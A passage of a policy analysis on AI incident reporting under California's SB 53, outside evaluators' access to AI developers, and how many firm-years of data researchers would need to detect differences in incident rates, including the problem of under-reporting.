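California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 2027, so outsiders won't know which developer had which incident. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries would be especially useful for studying safety culture, because they concern work that customers never see. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any developer was complying with the law.

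Outside assessors are gaining more access to AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November.

METR's earlier work with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face hack shows how much the terms of access can limit what investigators learn. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those answers would probably have revealed the most about OpenAI's safety culture.

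Researchers won't be able to use the three state laws for the kind of comparison they made with the "No safety, no promotion" laws. A Chinese firm could be in a province that hadn't yet passed a law, but an AI developer that sells across the United States falls under all three states' laws wherever it has its head office.

### How much data it would take

Suppose that developers with more government favour have four reportable incidents a year on average, that others have two, and that all of them report honestly. If incidents happen independently, the variance of each developer's yearly count equals its average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about this many firm-years in each group:

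n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 2) / (4 − 2)² ≈ 11.8

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. The 4 + 2 is the random variation in the two groups, and the 4 − 2 is the gap between them. Researchers would therefore need 12 firm-years in each group, such as four years of data on three developers. Smaller gaps or rarer incidents would require far more data.

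| Incidents a year, favoured developers | Incidents a year, others | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 142 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 118 |

A gap of 2.5 to 2 is 25 percent, the most that missed inspections alone would plausibly cause in ordinary workplaces. With three developers in each group, a gap that size would take 47 years to detect.

Even the estimate of 12 firm-years is optimistic, because accidents cluster. Fisman and Wang found that the distribution behind this formula fitted workplace deaths poorly. If the variance in accident counts were three times the average for favoured developers and twice the average for the others, researchers would need 32 firm-years in each group.

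Several years of data on one developer aren't independent, since a careless company tends to stay careless. The safest approach is to count each developer once. There are 20 ways to divide six developers into two groups of three. Even if each of the three favoured developers had more incidents than any of the other three, chance alone would produce that result 1 time in 20. A two-sided test also counts the reverse result, which raises the probability to 1 in 10, so the difference would not be significant at the 5 percent level, however large the gap.

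The assumption of honest reporting matters more than any of this. If favoured developers had four incidents a year but reported only half of them, the two groups would look identical. Researchers could check this with incidents that outsiders discover independently, as Hugging Face did. If outsiders found ten incidents at favoured developers, and the developers had already reported six of them to the state, they would probably be reporting about 60 percent of their incidents. The true reporting rate is likely to be lower, because incidents that outsiders notice are the hardest to hide. Researchers would need state reports that name the developers to make this comparison.
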